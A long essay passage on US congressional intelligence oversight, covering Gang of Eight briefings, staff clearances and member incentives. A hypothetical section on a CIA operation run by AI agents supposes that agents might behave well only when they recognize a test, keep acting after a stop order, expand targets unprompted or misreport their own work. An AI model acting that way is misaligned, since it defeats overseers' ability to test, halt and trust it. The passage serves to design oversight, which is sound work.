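- past incidents with chatbots that had raised concerns

The White House does not appear to have answered publicly. Raskin and Garcia had little leverage because they are in the minority and lead neither an intelligence nor a defense committee. An intelligence committee that wanted an agency's AI contracts would have more, because section 3092 requires the agency to hand over material about its intelligence activities. The section would probably not help a committee obtain Trump's conversation with Grok, because a president who asks a commercial chatbot how a population will react to its leader's capture may not involve any intelligence agency, even though that is a typical question for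 the CIA.

*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026), published days before Democrats won the House, described the letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if they won. Raskin and Garcia are now in line to chair their committees in January, when they could back their requests with subpoenas.

Even with a subpoena, a committee can obtain only records that someone kept. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires the White House to preserve its chatbot conversations. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI inputs and outputs when officials rely on them for decisions or official business. But each agency decides when its use of AI meets that standard, so an agency that treats an analyst's chatbot session as a personal convenience may have no record of it to give a committee.

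## Briefings limited to eight or four members

Before a covert action starts, the president must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees in writing. For the most sensitive operations, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the top member from each party on each intelligence committee. For sensitive activities that are not covert actions, such as a new way of intercepting communications, agencies sometimes tell only the four committee leaders, known as the Gang of Four.

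### How the rule began

The Gang of Eight rule came out of a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. In April 1980 President Carter sent helicopters to free them without telling Congress first. The military called off the mission after three helicopters broke down, and several Americans died when a helicopter collided with a refueling plane.

Director of Central Intelligence Stansfield Turner briefed the committees only afterward, and most members sympathized. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) reports that one senior Republican said telling more people put more lives in danger, and added, "To hell with the Congress." But Birch Bayh, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was furious that Carter had not trusted it. He suggested that future presidents tell a group of five or seven, so that "at least somebody in the oversight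 mechanism would know."

Later that year Congress settled on eight members. The rule was meant to give Congress more warning than it had received in April, and its sponsors expected the restriction to be temporary. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the eight would decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* found no such procedures in either committee's rules. Members who had attended the briefings said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures did exist.

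### What the president must do

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* lets the president limit notice when this is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", but does not define those words. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The negotiators explained that the exception was for operations so sensitive, or so risky to life, that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own officials just as tightly, but the statute includes neither explanation.

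A president who uses the exception has several duties, some of which Congress added in 2010:

- The eight must receive notice before the operation starts, with written reasons for leaving out everyone else. The chair of each committee gets a signed copy of the finding.
- The other committee members must learn that a limited notice exists and receive a "general description" of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.
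- Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or give new reasons for keeping it closed.
- The eight must hear in writing about any significant change to the operation. The president must consider factors such as the risk to life, the cost and the diplomatic damage if the activity leaked.
- The president must keep a record of which members learned of the finding, and when.

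At the 180-day review, the statute requires the president to give the new reasons only to the eight members, not to all committee members as the Congressional Research Service describes. A president can therefore renew the restriction repeatedly without explaining it to anyone new.

The president may also tell nobody in advance, but the law then requires the president to "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. This appears to mean that a president who didn't brief the eight members beforehand must later tell everyone on both committees, not just those eight.

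Congress and presidents disagree about what counts as timely. The negotiators in 1991 said it meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that deadline but would rely on his constitutional authority if he ever withheld notice for longer. His nominee to run the CIA, Robert Gates, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days.

### The Gang of Four

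Gang of Four briefings are a custom older than the intelligence committees, going back to the short oral briefings that agencies once gave a few senior legislators. Since 1980, agencies have used them mainly for sensitive collection programs. No statute requires the president to justify these briefings in writing or review them after 180 days. The division between the two groups is not strict, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Gang of Eight sometimes hears about sensitive activities other than covert action.

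Agencies defend Gang of Four briefings on the ground that their ordinary duty to inform the committees is subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. Congress said in 1980 that this language might justify withholding some details in "extremely rare circumstances". Before becoming CIA director in 2009, Leon Panetta said it could be prudent to tell only the committee leaders when a leak would endanger lives, and he promised to work out with them when to inform the full committees. Some critics consider these briefings unlawful because no statute provides for them.

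Leaders have sometimes shared what they heard. Bayh recalled agreeing with the committee's vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, to keep a couple of matters to themselves and to tell the whole committee about a couple of others. Rollins and Lange found that arguably no statute stops leaders from sharing either kind of briefing with committee members. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that the supposed ban on sharing is mostly convention.

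This convention can still be hard to break, because a leader who ignored it might be told less at the next briefing. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under President George W. Bush because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for small briefings is that some operations would fail, and people would die, if word got out. Telling eight people is safer than telling two committees and their staff, and it still gives leaders of both parties a chance to object. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed, and he had no patience with colleagues who said they could do nothing.

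The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. Defenders of these briefings also argue that the eight members could urge the committees not to refill it. But the eight would first have to tell the committees about the operation.

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, made the opposing case in a 2006 letter to Bush. She wrote that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Other critics say administrations use the briefings too often and share too little in them.

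### Rockefeller's letter

The warrantless surveillance program that Bush began after the September 11 attacks is a good test of Harman's complaint because one member wrote down his objections at the time. The NSA intercepted international communications of people in the United States without court approval if it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. Officials first briefed the four committee leaders on October 25, 2001.

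On July 17, 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing with CIA director George Tenet, NSA director Michael Hayden and the other three committee leaders. Rockefeller wrote Vice President Dick Cheney a letter by hand the same day. Media Matters (2006) reproduces most of the letter.

Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that the program raised "profound oversight issues". He was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and the security rules kept him from consulting staff or a lawyer, so he felt unable to "fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. He could not settle his concerns without more information and independent advice. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge amounts of data for signs of terrorism, and this made him more worried about where the administration was heading. He put a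 copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record.

Rockefeller later said that the administration never addressed his concerns and that he didn't know whether Cheney had seen the letter, according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*. The journalist James Risen's book *State of War* found no evidence of a reply, according to a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

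Meanwhile, lawyers who did have access were finding serious problems. A single Justice Department lawyer had written the program's legal opinions, and he left in May 2003. In August, a month after Rockefeller's letter, his replacement on the program began taking doubts about those opinions to the attorney general. Over the following months, he and a colleague did a review that Rockefeller had no means of doing, and concluded that the opinions misdescribed some of the program's activities and could not justify them.

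By March 2004 the Justice Department was refusing to approve parts of the program. The White House called the eight leaders to an emergency meeting and invited nobody from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue the program. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, the Democrats' Senate leader, disputed this. Gonzales had notes of the meeting, but Daschle said that at his own briefing in the White House Situation Room he could not take notes, bring staff or discuss what he heard with anyone.

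Some members also say the briefings left out important facts. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee when the program began, said nobody told him it would involve eavesdropping on Americans. Daschle complained of "omissions of consequence" and told Newsweek, "You don't even know what questions to ask."

The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. After Bush acknowledged it, Rockefeller released the letter. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, who had been at the same briefing, was scornful. The Washington Times (2005) quoted him as saying that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". He thought Rockefeller could have talked to him or objected at later briefings. Arlen Specter, a Republican who had once chaired the same committee, was closer to Rockefeller's view. He said the members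 in these briefings are "informed" but not consulted.

Rockefeller wrote in his letter that he needed the help of a lawyer or an engineer. Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have argued more, but arguing with Roberts would not have given either senator that help.

Rockefeller was hindered by his minority status as well as by secrecy, and even with good advice he would still have needed votes. In March 2006, with the program public, he asked the committee to conduct a thorough review, and it refused. In *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today*, Rockefeller (2006) accused Republican colleagues of preferring "to operate in the dark". The White House agreed to brief both full committees in May, when the program was more than four years old, and Rockefeller (2006) welcomed the agreement in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement*.

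The program may never have qualified for a Gang of Eight briefing. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2009 two of President Obama's nominees, Panetta and Dennis Blair, told the Senate the program was not a covert action, though neither had yet seen the classified details. If they were right, the administration could justify its small briefings only by custom and the "due regard" clause.

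### The House committee's attempt to change the rule

In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision to limit briefings away from the president. Its bill deleted the Gang of Eight rule and required that all members of both committees be told about covert actions, unless a committee chose to limit a briefing under its own written procedures. The committee accepted that secrets need protection, but said this had to be balanced against the constitutional need for oversight.

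Obama's White House objected to the bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009) called the existing rule part of a "fundamental compact" between Congress and the president, and warned that Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It also objected that the bill might force the executive branch to disclose internal legal advice. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the tradition the White House was defending dated only from 1980.

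The House backed down in stages. Early in 2010 it passed a weaker bill that kept briefings for the eight but added notification requirements, and the White House threatened to veto that too, according to Common Dreams' *Obama threatens veto greater intelligence oversight* (2010). Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers, so the dispute was between branches more than between parties.

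That September's compromise produced the "general description" and the 180-day review, but the president still chooses which members are briefed. Senator Kit Bond, the Senate committee's senior Republican, supported the compromise but admitted in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010) that the description requirement was "somewhat weaker" than the Senate's original language. Obama's *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010) weakened the requirement a little more by saying that it left "sufficient flexibility" to decide what a description should contain.

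### Notice of military operations in 2025 and 2026

Three recent disputes about the Gang of Eight concerned military operations that the covert action statute may not cover. The statute exempts traditional military activities and applies only when the government intends to hide its role. President Trump's administration announced all three attacks.

- **Iran, June 2025.** The White House said it made "courtesy calls" to the four party leaders before striking three nuclear sites, but couldn't reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, learned about the strikes on Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. The White House called its outreach bipartisan, but Jacobson (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says that it told only Republicans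 in advance.
- **Venezuela, January 2026.** Nobody in Congress received advance notice of the raid that captured Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that notice could have endangered the mission and American troops, and briefed the eight two days later.
- **Iran, February 2026.** Rubio briefed the eight for an hour on the Tuesday before the strikes and phoned them on Friday night, hours before the attack. He reached seven. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Himes was the one he missed, whereas Semafor's sources said that Himes did get a warning.

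Under a different law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president "shall consult with Congress" in every possible instance before sending forces into hostilities. That law does not mention the Gang of Eight. Telling the eight about a coming attack is a long-standing practice, and these cases suggest that a president can skip it without much consequence. The cases are little evidence of whether the eight receive legally required covert action findings, because the public can't see those findings.

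Trump explained the silence over Venezuela by saying Congress might leak. Jeffries had already challenged that argument after the 2025 strikes, saying the administration could not name any Gang of Eight briefing that had leaked.

The eight also had trouble getting an intelligence document in 2026. On February 2 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies let them see a whistleblower's complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The whistleblower had filed it more than nine months earlier, according to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026). PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reported that Warner said the law allowed 21 days and that the copy was heavily redacted. The eight had to return it after reading it. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from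 Senator Warner's office, adds that the committees had not received the intelligence report behind the complaint.

Gabbard called the accusation that she hid the complaint "a blatant lie" and said she had first seen it two weeks earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. Republicans rejected the complaint itself. Eight members who may read a redacted document once and must then return it are in much the same position as Rockefeller in 2003, whoever was right about Gabbard.

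### A briefing about an operation run by AI

In a hypothetical case, the CIA wants to slow a hostile country's missile program. It sets up AI agents that pose as recruiters online, contact 300 of the country's engineers and try to lure them into other jobs. The agents write the messages, decide whom to pursue and change their approach when it fails. The president signs a finding and limits notice to eight members of Congress. One of them, a senator who used to be a schoolteacher, goes to the briefing alone.

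A member can learn a lot without technical help by asking what the operation is for, what it costs, what happens to an engineer whose government finds the messages, and how that government would react if it traced them to the United States. Whether the operation is worth those risks is a political judgment, and she is as qualified to make it as anyone in the room.

Then she asks whether the AI is under control. The CIA director says that it is, and that officers review everything important. The director believes this. To find out whether it is true, the senator would need to ask questions like these, and understand the answers:

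- **What can the agents do without an officer's approval?** An instruction not to contact an engineer's family is weaker than software that makes such contact impossible.
- **How does the system measure success?** If it counts engineers who quit, it might learn that frightening them works better than offering them jobs.
- **How closely did the tests resemble the real operation?** A system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass and then misbehave in use.
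- **Has the supplier changed the model since those tests?** If so, the results may describe a system the agency no longer uses.
- **How often do officers reject what the agents propose?** An officer who approves 2,000 messages a day and rejects none may not be reading them.
- **What keeps running after someone orders a stop?** Scheduled messages could still go out, and other agents could carry on with tasks they had already received.
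- **Who could check the agents' own reports of what they did?** A summary written by the system being checked is poor evidence.

The senator could read these questions off a card, but following up on the answers is harder. Suppose the director answers the first one by saying that software stops the agents from contacting anyone who isn't on the list of 300 engineers. A technical adviser would still ask whether the agents can add names to the list.

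The senator might not learn from the finding whose model the CIA was using. The finding must specify whether the government plans to use outside parties in any significant way, but it does not have to name them. Government contractors, which would probably include the company that supplied the model, do not count as outside parties.

Changes to the operation could be even harder to report. When people run a covert action, someone usually decides to expand it and can tell the White House. The agents might expand this one by themselves. If engineers at a university in an allied country answered more often, the agents might start writing to them, creating the kind of diplomatic risk that the president must consider when deciding whether to notify the eight. But the president can't report a change that nobody at the CIA has noticed. Meanwhile, the 180-day review could keep the finding from committee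 members who might have known what to ask.

The obvious remedy is to let each leader bring a cleared technical adviser. This would add few people by comparison with those the CIA would already have told, including the engineers who built the system, the officers who run it and perhaps some of the supplier's staff. After Bush authorized the surveillance program, Hayden gathered 80 or 90 people in a conference room to explain it, far more than Rockefeller was asking to consult. An administration might still object that every extra person makes a leak more likely, and it might trust its own employees more than people who work for Congress.

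## Staff, clearances and technical knowledge

The senator in the hypothetical briefing had no adviser because the president had limited notice to eight members. Most intelligence reaches the committees without that restriction, so members can consult their staff. How much the staff can help depends on which aides are allowed to see the material and what those aides know.

### Who may read what

Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their office entitles them to classified information. Their aides do need one, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, a guide from the watchdog group POGO. The highest level is Top Secret, but aides need separate approval to see information about sensitive intelligence sources and methods, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Much of the committees' work involves SCI, and an aide with only a Top Secret clearance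 has to leave the room when it comes up.

SCI approval makes an aide eligible to see this material, but someone must still decide whether the aide needs to know a particular item. According to POGO, congressional rules leave that decision to the congressional office, while the executive branch leaves it to the agency that produced the information. Under the executive branch's approach, an agency could decide that an aide needs a finished assessment but not the record of how an AI system produced it.

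The table lists the current rules. Most come from the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), updated in May, and from the committees' rulebooks.

| Who | May they see SCI? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the two committees | Yes | Gang of Eight matters. The House chair may also agree to further limits if the executive branch asks in writing |
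| Other members of Congress | Sometimes | The House committee votes on individual requests. Senators must need the information for their work |
| Committee staff | Yes, once approved | They must need to know. In the House, the chair decides who sees the most restricted programs |
| Staff designees of Senate committee members | Yes, once approved | The chair and vice chair determine their access |
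| Senators' personal aides | One per senator | The aide must need to know |
| House members' personal aides | No | Two per member may have clearances, up to Top Secret |
| GAO auditors | A few | Agencies have long resisted GAO audits |

### Aides who answer to one member

Each member of the Senate committee has a cleared aide called a staff designee. The resolution that governs the committee, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, makes designees committee employees with desks in the committee's offices, but the committee may hire only the person the member chose. Designees get the same access to records and databases as the rest of the staff, as determined by the committee's two leaders.

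The House committee has no such arrangement. Under its 2025 rules, *HPSCI Rules 119th Congress*, the chair appoints the majority's staff and the ranking member appoints the minority's. Any other member who wants help with an SCI document has to ask an aide who works for one of those two. Just Security's *Schiff's First Order of Business for the House Intelligence Committee* argues that these aides have an "inherent conflict of interest", however professional they are. If a member doubts an AI system that the chair has championed, the staff may give honest advice, but the chair can assign them other work rather than let them spend a month on the question.

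House members have been trying to change this for a decade. In 2016 eight Democrats on the committee asked for $125,000 to pay for clearance reviews of their personal aides, and didn't get it, according to Roll Call's *Staff security clearances may vex House Intelligence members*. In 2019, when the committee was at the center of an impeachment inquiry, its rank-and-file members probably still had no personal aides to consult on the most sensitive evidence. The rules in force in May 2026 keep the ban. Members can't avoid it by sharing an aide with a committee, because the rules count a shared aide as personal staff.

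The ban applies even to aides who already have SCI approval from an earlier job or military reserve service. AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026), from an advocacy group that works on Congress, not AI, says that the background investigation for a Top Secret clearance is the same as the one for SCI. If that is right, approving these aides would not add to the cost of processing their clearances.

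The policy was in place by 1978, when Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, reaffirmed it in a letter to the Speaker of the House. Turner wanted to cut the number of congressional staff with access to SCI, then 431, but he made an exception for aides to party leaders on the grounds that the leaders "receive sensitive intelligence on a regular basis and require staff assistance." Just Security argues that the same is obviously true of everyone on the House intelligence committee.

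The Senate used to have the same restriction on personal aides. In early 2020 only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide with SCI approval, usually through a committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*. In November 2021 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced that every senator could nominate one personal aide for SCI approval, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The Congressional Research Service does not mention this change, probably because it relies on a Senate security manual last revised a year earlier, but AGI described the arrangement as current in March 2026. A member of the Senate committee can therefore have two SCI-cleared aides, a designee and a personal aide, while most members of the House committee have none.

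### A small staff, and where it comes from

The number of people who work for the committees is hard to find. The Senate does not seem to publish an official count of its staff, so the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* uses counts of names in telephone directories.

The best-known staffing figures are old. Zegart found that the Senate committee's full-time staff fell 15%, from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew 59%. The House committee's staff had grown but was still smaller than those of the Armed Services and Banking committees, even though the intelligence budget had doubled in ten years. The House committee's funding then rose 31% in 2017, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, a staff of 34 would be fewer than two people for each of today's 18 agencies, and they would also have to write the authorization bill,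 prepare hearings and vet nominees.

The committees often look for staff in the agencies they oversee. According to Just Security, it is not unusual for House committee staff to be former spies. Former officers are useful because they know which office keeps which records and can tell when a briefer is avoiding a question. They may also have held clearances, which can shorten the wait for a new one. But they may sympathize with old colleagues or hope to return to their agencies.

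A more basic limitation of former officers in overseeing AI is that their experience goes out of date. Someone who left the CIA in 2022 knows how analysts wrote and reviewed assessments then, but has never worked with the AI coworkers that the agency plans to give its analysts. The committees could instead borrow serving specialists. The Senate's resolution lets its committee use an agency's employees if the agency agrees and the committee pays for them, and the House committee's rules count such people as staff. These specialists would know the current systems well, but they would be checking the work of an employer to which they expected to return.

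In January, Jim Himes will probably appoint the House majority's staff, and the new Senate chair will control up to 60% of that committee's staff budget. Both could hire people with different skills, but new hires may not be useful for some time. Congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance, according to AGI, and cannot get an interim one as some executive branch employees can. The CIA wants to complete most of its technology purchases within six months. If the House committee hired an engineer on the day the agency started buying an AI system, the engineer might still be waiting for a clearance six months after the system arrived.

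### The reading rooms

Members and staff read most classified documents in the committees' own guarded offices. The Senate committee keeps them in a secure facility, and anyone who takes one out on committee business must return it for overnight storage, according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025). The House committee also forbids removing documents except for official business. Both committees keep a register of their classified papers that any member can consult.

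These rules make reading inconvenient. A member has to walk to the committee's offices between votes and fundraisers and read there, usually without a phone or personal aides. More than a decade ago, one intelligence staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of the members came in to read. That was one person's guess, but it fits the incentives described in the next section.

Staff therefore do most of the reading. The Senate committee's rules require staff to brief members before each meeting and, if a member asks, to list the relevant papers. This division of labor is reasonable as long as the staff can understand what they read.

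A reading room is also better suited to short documents, such as a twelve-page finished assessment, than to the records of AI agents. If an agency's AI agents completed 1,000 tasks a day, with 400 recorded steps in each, a single day's records would contain 400,000 steps, too many for anyone to usefully read from a binder. An investigator would need them in electronic form, with software to search them and a secure computer to run it on.

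### Congress's auditor

GAO audits programs across the government and could in principle supply some of the people the committees lack, but the intelligence agencies have mostly kept it out. They and the Justice Department insisted that GAO should not audit the CIA and many other intelligence agencies, and Zegart wrote that the ban had lasted more than forty years. At the time, around 2011, about 1,000 GAO employees had Top Secret clearances, but only 73 had SCI approval. That number may be quite different today.

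The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2010 made GAO audits of the intelligence agencies possible, but it let the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates those agencies, decide GAO's role. Zegart thought this made audits unlikely.

GAO may also have fewer people to offer. The House's legislative branch spending bill for fiscal 2027 would eliminate more than 1,000 GAO jobs, according to the *fy27 legislative branch summary*, a partisan document from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the bill. A cut of that size would make it harder for GAO to take on a new and difficult subject.

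### The case for keeping clearances few

Clearances are scarce partly for good reason, since every extra person with access might talk to a reporter, mishandle a document or attract a foreign spy. House policy is to keep its staff's clearances to "the absolute minimum required" for official business. Congressional aides may also be a greater risk than most cleared employees. They work in political offices where visitors come and go, and an aide who helps oversee all 18 agencies can learn secrets from many of them, while an agency officer usually sees only what one job requires. Even AGI, which recommends SCI approval for more House aides, proposes counterintelligence training for them.

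Giving SCI approval to one aide for each of the 435 House members would add very few people to those already cleared. In October 2017, 1.19 million people had a Top Secret clearance and access to classified information, according to POGO, and 435 more would increase that group by less than 0.04%. Not all of the 1.19 million could see SCI, but POGO believes that hundreds of thousands could, and 435 is only about 0.2% of 200,000.

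When Turner cut congressional access in 1978, the CIA's director of security wrote that the executive branch should set an example by cutting its own clearances. Congress kept its number of cleared people down, but the executive branch's grew enormously. In April 2019 the whole Senate had 284 staff with SCI approval.

I find the risk argument strongest against giving every member an aide and weakest against giving one to each member of the House intelligence committee. Those members already see the secrets, and there were only 22 of them in 2019.

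### What overseeing AI would add

Staff have overseen complicated technology before. An aide can ask why a spy satellite is late and twice the agreed price without understanding its optics, and can ask the same questions about an AI contract. But to judge whether an AI system was doing its job properly, an aide would need less common skills.

The first is judging evaluations, the tests that developers and agencies run to see how a model performs. Suppose an agency tells a committee that its system correctly identified the person in 480 of 500 test documents, a score of 96%. An aide with the right training would ask to see the 20 failures. They might all involve Arabic names with several English spellings, and be the only such names in the test. The system would then have failed every time on a kind of name that matters a great deal to the agency.

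Someone would also have to read system logs, which record what an agent did at each step. Take the agent that an officer asked to find out who finances a smuggling ring. At step 212 it misspells a suspect's name in a search of bank records, gets no results, concludes that the suspect has no accounts, and spends the next 300 steps looking at other people. Its report states, accurately, that a search found no accounts. Someone who can search the log could find the misspelling in minutes, but nothing in the report suggests a mistake.

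The most demanding job is testing the model directly. A tester might give it the same intercepts twice, changing only the speaker's nationality, to see whether its conclusion changes. The tests would need to run on the agency's classified network, because the agency's version may differ from the commercial one and may draw on different data.

Testing also raises a security problem. An aide with an account on an AI system could ask about anything in the databases it can reach, whereas an aide in a reading room sees one document at a time. The agency could more safely offer a copy that holds only old or invented data, but a system that behaves well on tidy test data can still behave badly on real data.

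The law may not give the committees a right to run such tests. Agencies must give them "material" about intelligence activities on request, but it is unclear whether that includes a working AI system. A committee could argue that a model, like a manual, is a record of how an agency reaches its judgments. The agency might answer that its test results are enough, or that its contract with the supplier forbids sharing the model.

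No public source shows whether either committee employs people who can do any of this. The Senate committee's rules require it to have a team capable of auditing the agencies, and the people who lead its audits must have training or experience in accepted auditing standards. Neither committee's rules require anyone who understands AI or computer science, though an engineer could easily be working there under a general title.

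Both committees can also hire cleared consultants, which might be the quickest way to get an AI specialist. The Senate committee's rules call for relying on full-time employees as far as practicable, but they don't rule out hiring an expert for a particular investigation.

### How many reports would someone have to read?

A committee without specialists could still have an aide read a random sample of an agency's AI-written reports. Whether this would work depends on how rare the flaws are. Suppose that one report in 1,000 is seriously flawed and that the aide recognizes every flaw. The chance that any one report is sound is 0.999, and the chance that 300 reports are all sound is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times. The chance of finding at least one flawed report is therefore:

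1 − (0.999)^300 ≈ 0.26

The aide has about a 26% chance of finding anything wrong. Reading more reports raises that chance but takes a long time, even at ten minutes each.

| Reports read | Chance of finding at least one flaw | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 50 hours |
| 693 | 50% | about 116 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 500 hours |

Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work, which one of the committees could just about spare for one agency. A smaller sample would not justify much confidence. If one report in 100 were flawed, ten times the rate in this example, an aide who read 300 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no flawed ones.

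The calculation works for any set of reports, whoever wrote them, as long as the aide picks them at random. But it ignores the useful fact that copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of case, so their errors cluster. Human analysts make different mistakes from one another, and finding one analyst's error reveals little about the others.

If all the flawed reports concern one subject that makes up 1% of the agency's output, one report in ten on that subject is flawed. An aide who reads only 29 of those reports has a 95% chance of finding a flaw, and the work takes about five hours instead of 500. The aide has to pick the right subject, but a tester who tried a few dozen cases on each of the agency's main subjects would have a good chance of hitting it, and one discovery could expose hundreds of errors. In this respect a committee could check an AI-staffed agency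 more thoroughly than it ever checked a human one, because testers can give an AI the same evidence fifty times, changing one detail each time, and get fifty fresh answers, which they can't do with a human analyst.

The other complication is that the calculation assumed the aide would recognize a flawed report, but many flaws, such as a missing intercept, can't be seen by reading the report. If the aide recognizes only one flaw in ten, they would have to read 3,000 reports to have the same 26% chance that 300 gave before.

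The hypothetical system that underestimated militias had this kind of flaw. Each of its estimates looked plausible, so an aide could read all 6,000 of its reports and find nothing wrong. An engineer could probably spot the difference in an afternoon by giving the old and new versions the same 50 militia files, if the agency had kept the old version and let the engineer run both.

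## Why legislators gain little from overseeing intelligence

Before a committee's engineer could test an agency's AI system, a member of Congress would have to decide that the work was worth doing. Most members put their time into work that helps them win re-election, and overseeing spies hardly helps. Zegart, who developed this argument with Julie Quinn, thinks it explains much of what is wrong with the committees.

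### Voters, lobbies and districts

Voters rarely choose a candidate because of foreign policy, let alone intelligence. In the two decades before Zegart wrote, foreign policy never topped the list of issues voters named as most important in a presidential election, and in 1996 and 2000 it came last. One member of Congress told her that people back home "don't care how I vote on Bosnia". Intelligence interests voters even less, because most of it is secret and much of the rest is bureaucratic.

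In other fields, interest groups make up for voters' inattention by giving members of Congress free information and rewarding the ones who use it. But only about 4% of the interest groups in a 2008 directory (1,101 of 25,189) dealt with foreign policy. Secrecy also restrains the companies that profit from intelligence. Defense contractors could campaign openly for the F-22 fighter, a $28 billion program, but a company that builds spy satellites has to lobby in private, and the member whose district contains the factory can't say much about it.

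Geography further weakens legislators' incentive to oversee intelligence. People who care about the subject are scattered across the country, so no member has to learn it to please a district. Iowa, by contrast, has many farmers, so Senators James Harlan and Tom Harkin both sat on the Agriculture Committee, although they represented the state in different centuries and belonged to different parties. Zegart says intelligence has no equivalent of Iowa. Virginia comes closest, since the CIA has its headquarters there and one of the state's senators, Mark Warner, leads the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee. But voters who work for the agencies or their contractors may care more about jobs and budgets than about close scrutiny.

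Members also can't tell voters what they do on the committees. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, told Zegart that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on one, and called the work an act of patriotism. The main exception is a member who wants to run for president and needs national security credentials.

### Few people can raise the alarm

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained more optimistically why Congress seems to do so little oversight. They distinguished police patrols, in which legislators routinely inspect agencies, from fire alarms, in which legislators wait for someone outside to complain. If the government stops sending pension checks, for example, pensioners will phone their representative within days. The representative learns about the problem without having to look for it, helps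 to fix it and gets the thanks. A legislature that relied on fire alarms could therefore look inactive and still catch most of the problems that mattered to voters.

According to Anderson's (2011) review of her book, *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, Zegart thinks this reassuring picture is wrong for intelligence. Hardly anyone outside the agencies knows enough to complain. If an official improperly searches an American's messages, that person will probably never find out, and a foreigner harmed by an agency's mistake has no representative to call. An officer who knows about a problem can break the law by telling a reporter, or can file a formal complaint and wait. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than nine months to reach eight members of Congress.

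Reporters gave the most prominent warnings, in the 1970s and again in 2005, but they came late. The New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance program about four years after it began. To catch problems earlier, the committees have to look for them routinely, and they do that work in secure rooms where voters can't see it.

### What the counts measure

Zegart's counts fit this account, with the intelligence committees at or near the bottom for both hearings and bills. She took her hearing data from the Congressional Record's daily digest, for seven Senate and eight House committees. The House Intelligence Committee lagged behind other committees besides Foreign Affairs. In 2005 it held 23 hearings, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Oversight held 91. Her bill data covered only four Senate committees. Intelligence considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for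 Foreign Relations and 161 for Banking.

The hearing sample left out the Armed Services committees, which would have been the closest comparison because they also oversee secret programs. Anderson objects more broadly that hearings and bills are features of bad oversight as well as good. A committee could hold a hundred hearings at which an agency head reads the same statement. He still finds the comparison useful because good oversight needs a minimum of attention.

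Counts of public hearings may be better evidence of legislators' incentives than of the quality of their oversight. A member can use video of a sharp question in a campaign advertisement only if the hearing was public. Zegart cites intelligence scholar Loch Johnson's finding that the two intelligence committees averaged fewer than two public hearings a year between 1975 and 1990.

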